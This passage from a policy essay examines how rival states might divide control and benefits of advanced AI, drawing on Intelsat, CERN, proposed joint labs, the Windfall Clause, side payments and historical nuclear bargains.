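| Consortium like Intelsat | Divided by investment | Divided, with an American majority | Partly divided |
| Laboratory like CERN | Little to divide | One vote per member | With the host, but results are public |
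| Joint US-China laboratory | Each side profits from its own version | Not settled | Each side runs its own copy |

Physical control matters most if q is high. A state that holds the machines and expects to dominate the others can stop paying dividends and ignore votes.

### Shares in a company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In one version, a single American company sells shares to private investors, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States. Any one country might be able to hold up to 20 percent.

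Shareholdings could insure states against losing the race. Suppose the United States and China each owned 20 percent of the other's AI industry, and the winner's industry earned all 10,000 units in Forethought's example. The winner would keep 8,000 and the loser would receive 2,000. If each state had an even chance of winning and valued resources logarithmically, it would value this arrangement as much as 4,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal.

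An AI company can divide its profits and its votes differently. Bostrom suggests classes of shares that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each but the same right to profits. If the founders held 1 percent of all shares, all in the highest class, and everyone else held shares in the lowest, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he allows that the company might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A rival could then receive substantial income but have little influence over the company.

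Even a shareholder with many votes would be subject to the host country's laws. The American government could block a product, vet the company's staff or forbid it to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom therefore expects rivals might build their own AI even if they trusted the United States to respect their shares. He thinks shareholding might make them hurry less, and could persuade them to step back if racing clearly carried an extreme risk. He compares shareholding with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership.

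The right to income also depends on the host government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In a serious crisis, when China would most need the insurance its American shares provide, it would have to expect those shares to be frozen too.

### Sharing satellites

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Nineteen countries were on its original list of members in 1964. Each had votes in proportion to its investment, as the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) shows:

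| Members | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |
| Twelve other European states together | 9.9% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European state had to agree. If the members had not agreed on certain urgent matters, such as budgets and launches, after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, exactly what those three countries held. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days, but they needed help from another member to block them after that.

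New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would have reduced the American share to 50.6 percent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the original American share as 60.1 percent, but that share would have fallen just below half if new members had taken the full 17 percent.

The members owned the satellites in what the treaty called undivided shares, meaning that each had a fraction of the whole system rather than particular satellites. Physical control was less equal, because an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Contractors had to let every member use their inventions in the system without paying royalties, but the treaty exempted anything to do with launchers. A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead, so the United States kept the technology with the greatest military value while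 sharing the business.

Intelsat worked well. It covered the whole globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States also kept its promise to renegotiate the terms. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT gave up managing the system by 1979. But all parties to the first agreement had expected the American lead to shrink. As Forethought notes, the United States might be less willing to give up influence over AI if its lead were growing. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up a smaller system of its own in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies can share a valuable technology, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals can share one that might let either dominate the other.

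### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes adapting this model. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop AGI for it. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent.

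The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to train it to follow, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition may matter more, because companies would get no votes for their shares. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. Its partners would then have to rely on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

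China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because the plan assumes that Washington would refuse to accept it as one. Even with 20 percent of the votes, China could not block a major decision. If it kept training its own frontier models, the members would shut it out of trade in AI. The plan gives America's allies a real part in decisions but offers China mainly income and access in return for giving up its own programme.

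### Laboratories like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, divides control more equally. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. The laboratory earns little, so the members share knowledge instead of profits.

If a jointly owned AI laboratory published its model weights, its host country could not take a model back from partners that had already copied it. But criminals and states outside the agreement could also copy the model. The members could instead share the weights only among themselves, though any member could then lose access to later models.

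Russia was not a member of CERN, but its institutes helped to build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. Russian institutes lost their part in the work, while the collider remained at CERN.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China. Such a partnership would have to be very large. The blueprint forecast that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. The partnership would not divide any of the stakes between the United States and China, but it might make their rivalry less like a two-state contest,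 in which, according to Snidal, worries about relative gains are strongest.

Physical control could also be divided the way Airbus divides production. Factories in several countries make different parts of each aircraft, so no partner can easily carry on alone. The chip industry is already divided in a similar way, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But once a state has enough chips, it can run a finished model without anyone's help.

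### A laboratory owned by both rivals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to own the world's best AI developer together. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could let its rival catch up by sending it a copy. But a promise to exchange models would not be believable, because either state could secretly develop a better model and share the worse one. They think a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it stayed ahead of all other labs.

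One hypothetical arrangement is a merger of a leading American AI company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with both governments putting their AI funding into the merged laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power used to run models, since a country with 10,000 times fewer chips could run 10,000 times fewer copies of its model.

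They prefer this to an agreement to limit AI, because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. Giving up missiles, by contrast, saves money that the state can spend on schools or hospitals.

Of these proposals, the joint laboratory goes furthest in dividing physical control between rivals, because each would have its own copy of the model and the chips to run it. However, Goldstein and Salib do not settle where the training computers would be located, or what would happen if the two governments disagreed about whether a model was safe to release.

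Even if the joint laboratory is the best one, a state could gain a secret lead by adding its own secret discoveries to the shared ones, as in Kokotajlo's model. Suppose the joint laboratory makes 160 discoveries a year and one state's secret project makes another 20. After a year, that state has 180 discoveries and its partner has 160. The lead equals about a month and a half of the laboratory's work, and it grows by the same amount each year. A joint laboratory would therefore keep a cheater's lead short but not prevent it, and even a short lead could matter if AI began to improve itself quickly.

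### When the owners hold different beliefs

Joint owners also have to agree on what their AI system should do. If two nations can't agree, each may prefer to build its own system, which could lead to an arms race. Partly to prevent this, Critch and Russell (2017) ask in *Servant of Many Masters* what policy a shared system should follow when its owners differ in both what they want and what they expect to happen.

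They look for a policy that is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Each owner judges by its own beliefs. An older theorem by Harsanyi covers owners who have the same beliefs. The system gives each owner's goals a fixed weight and does whatever brings the highest weighted total. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights are not generally enough when beliefs differ. An efficient system has to shift its priorities towards the owner whose predictions turn out better:

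new weight ∝ old weight × probability the owner gave to what happened

Suppose two owners start with equal weights. The first gives an event an 80 percent chance and the second gives it 20 percent. If the event happens, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new weights are 80 and 20 percent. If it does not happen, they are 20 and 80 percent. If the first owner is right about two such events, and both owners consider them independent, its weight rises to 94 percent, and after three it is over 98 percent.

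Critch and Russell illustrate the reason with a cake. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, whatever its colour. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer to bet on the colour. A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests could not carry out the bet, because the weights would have to depend on the colour.

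The same logic applies to owners who disagree about AI's course. Suppose American officials see an 80 percent chance that AI will soon speed up its own development, and Chinese officials see a 20 percent chance. An efficient joint system would put more weight on American goals if the acceleration came and more on Chinese goals if it did not. If each state's utility were the logarithm of its resources, these weights would also be the states' shares of the resources. The state whose forecast was closer would receive 8,000 of Forethought's 10,000 units, and the other would receive 2,000. Before the outcome was known, each state would value this arrangement as much as about 6,060 guaranteed units, compared with 5,000 from an even split.

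Disagreement of this kind can prevent an ordinary deal, but it helps here because each owner expects to gain from the other's mistake. This gain depends on the disagreement, unlike the gain from Forethought's early deals.

The result should also worry states that fear domination, because a system that began with equal owners could end up serving almost entirely one of them, and the loser would have agreed to this in advance. In the example, the United States would gain priority in the case where control of AI was becoming more valuable, and China might then want to leave. Critch and Russell recognise this problem and expect better negotiations only if the owners are still willing to honour the contract once its bets are settled. Two states could set a minimum weight for each owner, say 30 percent. They would give up some of the expected gain, but the loser would have less reason to break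 the agreement.

The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and leave the system alone after building it. States would not reliably do either. A state would have a reason to speed up AI development if fast progress would increase its weight.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US plan to put the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology under international ownership. An international authority would have owned or managed uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs, and it would have licensed and inspected safer activities. Most proposals for sharing AI leave this kind of physical control largely with national governments.

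Baruch's plan built on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared for the State Department. The report addressed the danger that a host country might seize the plants on its territory. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so a government that seized the local ones would gain only part of the total and would alert the other countries. They would have plants of their own and time to respond.

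The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Soviet Union also rejected Baruch's demand that no state be able to veto punishment for violations, and it expected that an authority with a majority friendly to Washington would serve American interests. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it never took effect.

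Stalin was already building a bomb, so he might have refused any terms. But a joint AI project would face the same timing problem. The leader would have to hand over its methods before it knew its rival had stopped working alone, or the rival would have to stop while still behind. Whichever side moved first would be weaker if the other then withdrew.

### How Britain lost its share of the bomb

Britain and the United States agreed to build the atomic bomb together. British research had helped persuade American officials that a uranium bomb was possible. When the American project grew much larger, its leaders restricted what they told the British. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, and British scientists went to work in the United States, including at Los Alamos.

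The agreement gave Britain important rights over decisions. Neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain's right to income was weak, because Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. The United States had almost all the physical control, since the main factories and the weapons laboratory were there.

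In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It banned sharing secret information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was secret, and McMahon later said that he would have treated Britain differently if he had known. Roosevelt and Churchill had also secretly agreed in 1944 to continue their cooperation after the war.

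Britain still had its scientists and what they had learned. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Britain also had some influence over uranium supplies from the Belgian Congo. In 1948 it let the United States take more of the ore and gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain tested hydrogen bombs.

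A host country can therefore cut off even a close ally, without having planned to when the partnership began. To cut off Britain, the United States needed only a change of political mood and possession of the factories, not a decisive strategic advantage. Similarly, an American president who promised China or Europe a part in an AI project could not be sure that Congress would keep the promise.

### Protecting partners from the host

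The most direct lesson from the McMahon Act is that the host's legislature should know about the agreement and approve it. Bostrom wants governments to write their promises not to seize the company into laws and treaties. Congress can repeal a law, so he also relies on investors. If many rich and influential Americans owned shares alongside foreigners, they would have reason to oppose a seizure that weakened everyone's property rights. Britain had no such group on its side when Congress passed the Act in 1946. But American shareholders might support a law that made them richer by excluding foreign ones.

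Other protections divide physical control. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Forethought's plan would put half of them outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

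These rules protect the partners from the United States acting alone, but not from a majority. The United States and five others could unlock the weights and exclude the remaining three. If any one founder can use the shutdown switches, the risk there is that a single founder misuses them. If each of the nine independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so each year, the annual chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9 percent. Bostrom mentions a system in which several parties would have to act together to disable the chips. This would reduce wrongful shutdowns, but a partner could no longer protect itself by acting alone.

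The host might also bypass the devices. Chips need usable weights while they run a model, so a host that controlled the building might copy the weights or disconnect the switches. Partners could threaten to stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines, as Forethought suggests, much as Britain used its influence over uranium. Cutting off supplies would slow the host's future growth but not affect the chips it already had.

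Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would protect a partner differently, because each state would already have the latest model and about half of the computing power for running it. If the United States hosted the laboratory and expelled China, China would lose only later models. It would be in a much better position than Britain was in 1946, when Britain knew how to make a bomb but lacked the plants to produce the material for one. However, China would need computers for training models as well as for running them. Whether it could catch up would depend on how much better the next few models were than the one it had.

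## Can benefit sharing and side payments win a rival's consent?

If a host country can cut off its partners in a joint AI project, a share in the project may be worth little to a rival. The leader could instead keep full control and pay the rival to accept its lead. Fearon doubted indivisibility partly because states can make such side payments. In an AI race, the rival would have to value the offer as much as its own chance of winning and believe that the leader would pay.

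### What a leader could transfer

A country can share the benefits of AI in three ways, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It can share the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can also give access to finished systems or hand over part of the money AI earns.

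From a rival's point of view, the main differences are whether the provider can take the benefit back and whether it helps the rival build its own AI:

| Transfer | Can the provider take it back? | Does it help the rival build AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to models | Yes, at any time | A little |
| Rented computing power | Yes, at any time | Yes, while it lasts |
| Money | Not after the rival has spent it | Yes, if the rival spends it on AI |
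| Chips | No, but it can stop selling more | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Training methods | No | Yes |

The transfers that a rival can rely on are mostly the ones that make it a stronger competitor. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in renting out computing power because the provider can adjust or withdraw it. A rival would see this as a reason not to depend on it, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce recipients. They also warn that sharing technology can make a race worse, because a state that was too far behind to compete may join once the leader's help gives it a chance of winning.

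Most proposals are meant for countries that are unlikely to lead in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes shared technology as a way to persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to sign a safety agreement. In one scheme it reviews, states that met the safety standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not, making market access the reward for joining. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) is concerned with the billions of people, especially outside the rich world, whom AI development may leave behind.

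China, by contrast, can build advanced AI itself, and American companies already withhold from it benefits that they sell almost everywhere else. In January 2025 it was one of the few countries where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable.

Dennis and colleagues briefly consider sharing with competitors. If the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might offer them limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be harder politically than helping poorer countries. Rivals do share some things when both clearly gain. For example, the United States gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in space.

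### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also make the payments. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. They would promise this before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. What a company owed would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets:

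| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10 percent.

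The promise costs little to make because a company will probably never have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate its present cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning that much. But a company that did earn it would have a strong reason to escape the obligation through accounting tricks or open refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably could not prevent deliberate refusal. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

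The clause would also give a rival state very little. If $488 billion were divided equally among ten billion people, each would get $49, when average output per person would be about $27,000. Even a company whose profits equalled the entire world's output would keep 53 percent of them.

Benefit sharing might still slow a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that if every competitor has promised to give away part of the winnings, all are competing for a smaller prize. In the earlier example of the RAND model, the winner received 10 and the loser 2, and a country that accelerated alone gained 1.6 on average at a cost of 1. If the winner had to give 4 of its 10 units to other countries, the gain would fall to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the cost, so neither country would want to accelerate alone.

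Giving the loser 2 units, as in that earlier example, has the same effect but takes half as much from the winner. Each country then expects 6 units if neither accelerates. If the winner instead gives 4 units to outsiders, each country expects only 4, less than the 5 it would expect from racing with no agreement. Both would therefore reject the gift to outsiders unless they cared about the recipients.

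### Offers made in 2025 and 2026

The most valuable recent transfer between the two rivals was a sale of chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, now two generations behind its best chip, to approved Chinese customers. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions set by a rule published in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers bought, Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The US government also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way to China.

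China turned out not to want many of the US-approved chips. Nvidia sold it $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the company said that it had stopped shipping them and expected no more sales. Nvidia did not explain why, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

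China's reluctance to depend on an American supplier does not show whether it would accept payment for restraint in AI, because the published conditions did not require such restraint.

Both governments also offer AI to other countries. In 2024 an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for training and access to AI in developing countries. A presidential order of July 2025 promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. China lists shared benefits among the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative and has signed its own partnerships. These programmes help each government win friends in its competition with the other. The sums are also small, and the American-led pledge is about one three-thousandth of what American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025.

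The largest proposed payments would go to Americans. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a stake of between 1 and 5 percent to start a fund that would pay returns to citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has a wider plan in which six large companies would each give the government 5 percent of their shares. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* puts the total at about $800 billion and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 percent. Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its shares to a fund to address problems AI causes, and Elon Musk says he will give every American child one share in SpaceX, as Mint's *Safety net cue* reports.

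Altman's $800 billion comes to about $2,300 per American, or less than $100 per person worldwide. A president who wanted to send part of it to China would have to persuade voters who could otherwise have received the money. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

Hill and Menke object that Altman's fund would eventually run out, and they want a permanent one that pays out of its returns. A rival should also prefer this, because a state that owns productive assets depends less on the payer's goodwill than one that relies on annual payments.

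### Can income make up for lost power?

In Forethought's example, each state has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1, and would accept 100 guaranteed units instead. The example assumes that China would not mind living under a dominant United States as long as it was rich enough, and a government that did mind would ask for more than 100.

Suppose that being dominated reduces the value of any outcome by L, on the same logarithmic scale. If L = 1, being dominated is as bad as losing nine-tenths of one's resources. A race at even odds is worth 2 − L/2 to China, because it has only a 50 percent chance of being dominated. Accepting r units and an American victory is worth log r − L, because China is then certain to be dominated. China should therefore accept only if log r is at least 2 + L/2:

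| Being dominated is as bad as losing | Payment China needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 units |
| 90% of its resources | 316 units |
| 99% | 1,000 units |
| 99.9% | 3,162 units |
| 99.99% | 10,000 units |

In the bottom row, the payment would use up the whole prize. In the rows above it, income can compensate for lost power, but it soon becomes large enough to restore some of that power. A state with 3,162 units could spend its money on weapons, and its rival, with 6,838, would have only about twice as much. To stay dominant, the United States would have to control how China used the money, which would make the offer less attractive to China.

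Japan and West Germany accepted a similar exchange after 1945. They lived with limits on their armed forces and grew rich under American protection. But they had already lost a war and feared the Soviet Union, whereas China has not been defeated and has its own nuclear weapons.

### Why most of the payment would have to be a promise

A rival does not need to trust a payer who pays in full beforehand. In Forethought's example, full payment beforehand is impossible because each side has only 10 units today. Even if the United States gave China everything it had, China would hold 20 units, a fifth of the 100 it needs. The rest would have to come from wealth that will not exist until somebody builds the AI. Forethought notes the same difficulty with private deals. These often use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, but nobody can put money they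 don't yet have into escrow.

China would therefore have to give up the race first and wait for most of its payment. Suppose that it does so, and that domination does not matter to it apart from the resources it would lose. The table shows how likely the United States must be to pay before China prefers the promise to a race at even odds:

| Total promised | If a broken promise leaves China with 1 unit | If China keeps its own 10 units | If it also keeps 5 units paid in advance |
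|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 units | 67% | 50% | 45% |
| 5,000 units | 54% | 37% | 33% |

China could accept a promise of exactly 100 units only if it were certain the promise would be kept, but it could accept a larger one despite some doubt. In these figures, an advance also helps China less than being sure of keeping what it already has. If China were promised 5,000 units, being sure of keeping its own 10 would lower the trust it needs from 54 to 37 percent, and adding the advance would lower it only to 33 percent.

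A dominant state could also take back a payment it had made in advance. The United States could reduce this risk by paying in forms that are hard to seize, such as medical treatment or the training of engineers. It could also pay in instalments as the new wealth arrived, with China giving up part of its programme in return for each one. Each side would then risk only one instalment at a time, provided that no single step gave the United States a decisive advantage.

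### What happened to three nuclear bargains

Governments have often offered money, technology or promises of security to states that agreed to do without nuclear weapons. The widest such bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology and committed its nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

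The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has for decades helped countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, though poorer members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have not always received as much help as they wanted. The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals since the Cold War but still have nuclear weapons. Almost every state has joined the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It is hard to say how much of this success the technical help explains, because many members never wanted a bomb and others had American protection.

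Civilian nuclear help also made it easier to build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. The problem would be worse with AI, because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models.

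Ukraine gave up weapons that were already on its territory. It inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that, over ten months, Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of uranium for its power stations, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost. The exchange worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

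Ukraine also wanted to be safe from Russia after giving up its warheads. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its independence and borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking these promises and did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine may have had little better choice in 1994, since it might not have been able to maintain the weapons. But it kept the fuel it had received for its warheads, while Russia broke the promises meant to keep it safe.

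Under the Agreed Framework it signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor that made its plutonium and stopped building two larger ones. In return, the United States promised to organise the construction of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running. North Korea would get the key nuclear parts only after inspectors had checked its past production of plutonium.

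Both sides kept the parts of the deal that they could exchange year by year. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and the oil came, though often late because many members of Congress disliked the deal. The reactors fell years behind, and the builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. By then North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment and the oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

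These cases support paying in instalments but also show its limits. States can exchange oil and reactor fuel in small amounts over years, but a promise not to invade a weaker country is never completely fulfilled, and the stronger state can break it at any time. A state that gave up its AI programme would need that kind of promise, as Ukraine did.

### Side payments in the laboratory

In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta tested whether people can avoid a conflict by paying a rival. Before two players bought chances of winning a prize, as in the coin-flip experiments, one could offer to pay the other to give up the contest. In one version, a player who accepted the payment had to stay out of the contest. In the other, that player could keep the money and compete anyway.

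If the prize is worth 100 and the players are equally strong, fighting is in theory worth 25 to each. If the deal is binding, the first player should offer just over 25 and the second should accept. If the deal isn't binding, the second player should take any offer and then fight anyway, so the first should offer nothing.

Binding payments prevented many conflicts, but players made more equal offers than the theory predicts, and 30 percent of those who received a binding offer rejected it. Non-binding offers also left players better off, though by less. Avoiding conflicts accounted for 87 percent of the gain from binding offers but only 39 percent of the gain from non-binding ones, where the rest came from players who still fought but spent less on fighting. A payment that fails to prevent a race might therefore still make it less intense.

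In a second experiment, *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (2014), Kimbrough and Sheremeta used only non-binding payments and let some players earn the right to make the offer. Pairs were 44 percent more likely to avoid a conflict when the players had earned their roles than when roles were assigned at random, partly because players who had earned the right made larger offers. But those players also spent more on fighting if their offer failed to prevent a conflict. A government that believed it had earned its lead in AI might likewise make a generous offer, then race harder if the rival refused.

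In both experiments, only the player who received the money could cheat. In an AI deal, the greater danger is that the payer would cheat after the rival had stopped racing. The players in the experiments were also competing for small sums of money, so money was a natural substitute for what they gave up.

### When an offer of money hardens opposition

People sometimes refuse to trade what they value most and are insulted by offers to buy it. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and two colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Nearly half of the settlers said that giving up any of the land was never permissible, however great the benefit. More than half of the students said the same about Jerusalem, and over four-fifths of the refugees about their right to return to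 their former homes.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal. In the first, their own side gave up something many of them held sacred. The second added a material benefit for their side, such as a large sum of money. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred, without any material benefit to the participant's side.

Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, those who read the version of the deal with a material benefit were angrier about it and more inclined towards violent opposition than those who read the version without one. A sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect, although it gave them no material benefit. People who did not regard the issue as sacred did not react against the money. The experiment measured what people said about imaginary deals, and leaders negotiating in private might be more willing to trade.

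A national technology programme can provoke the same reaction. Morteza Dehghani, Atran, Ginges and others surveyed Iranians online about their country's nuclear programme in 2010. Only a fairly small group regarded nuclear energy as sacred, but offers of economic rewards for giving it up made that group angrier and more opposed to a deal. The researchers did not find this effect for nuclear weapons. The technology's danger or power therefore did not determine whether people would trade it.

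Nobody has run this experiment on AI. Most Chinese and American citizens probably do not regard their country's AI as sacred, although leaders who keep linking it to national greatness could change that. A cautious side could add a sacrifice of its own to any payment. If the United States offered to open its own laboratories to Chinese inspectors, for example, China might find it easier to accept American money without appearing to sell its independence.

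## Could a division be enforced once one side is ahead?

Two states could try to enforce a division of AI's benefits by delivering them in instalments, as the United States did with fuel oil for North Korea. Such an arrangement works as long as each side wants the next instalment. No court can force the states to comply, so each has to expect that it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

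### When cheating happens only once

Suppose that keeping a deal is worth 1 to each state in every period. A state that cheats gets T immediately and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops cooperating. Let w again be the value of a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now, so that keeping the deal for ever is worth 1/(1 − w). Neither state cheats if this is at least T, which means that

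w ≥ 1 − 1/T.

If cheating yields 2, w has to be at least 0.5. That minimum rises to 0.9 if cheating yields 10 and to 0.99 if it yields 100. Patient states can therefore resist a large temptation to cheat, but only because their partner can still punish them.

If one act of cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage, the partner has no way to punish it. The cheater then gets T in every period, which is worth T/(1 − w). This is more than the 1/(1 − w) from continued cooperation whenever T is above 1, so no degree of patience is enough to deter cheating.

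But an attempt to cheat can fail if the rival discovers it in time. In Forethought's example, an even split gives each state 5,000 of the 10,000 units, and a successful cheater would take them all. The table shows how likely success must be before cheating is worth trying:

| If the attempt fails | State values resources proportionally | State values resources logarithmically |
|---|---|---|
| The cheater falls to 1 unit | 50% | 92% |
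| The two states race at even odds | Any chance | 85% |
| The deal continues as before | Any chance | Any chance |

A cautious state that already has a good share will try to take more only if it is nearly certain to succeed. Even an 8 percent chance of discovery could deter it if discovery would ruin it. But if a failed attempt has no penalty, even good inspections will not deter anyone.

### Growing in step

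Forethought suggests that the two states could grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dominate the other. Each would answer a small violation with a small retaliation. This would work only if each state could see what the other had, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. The American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arsenals roughly followed this plan, with satellites and on-site inspections to check the numbers.

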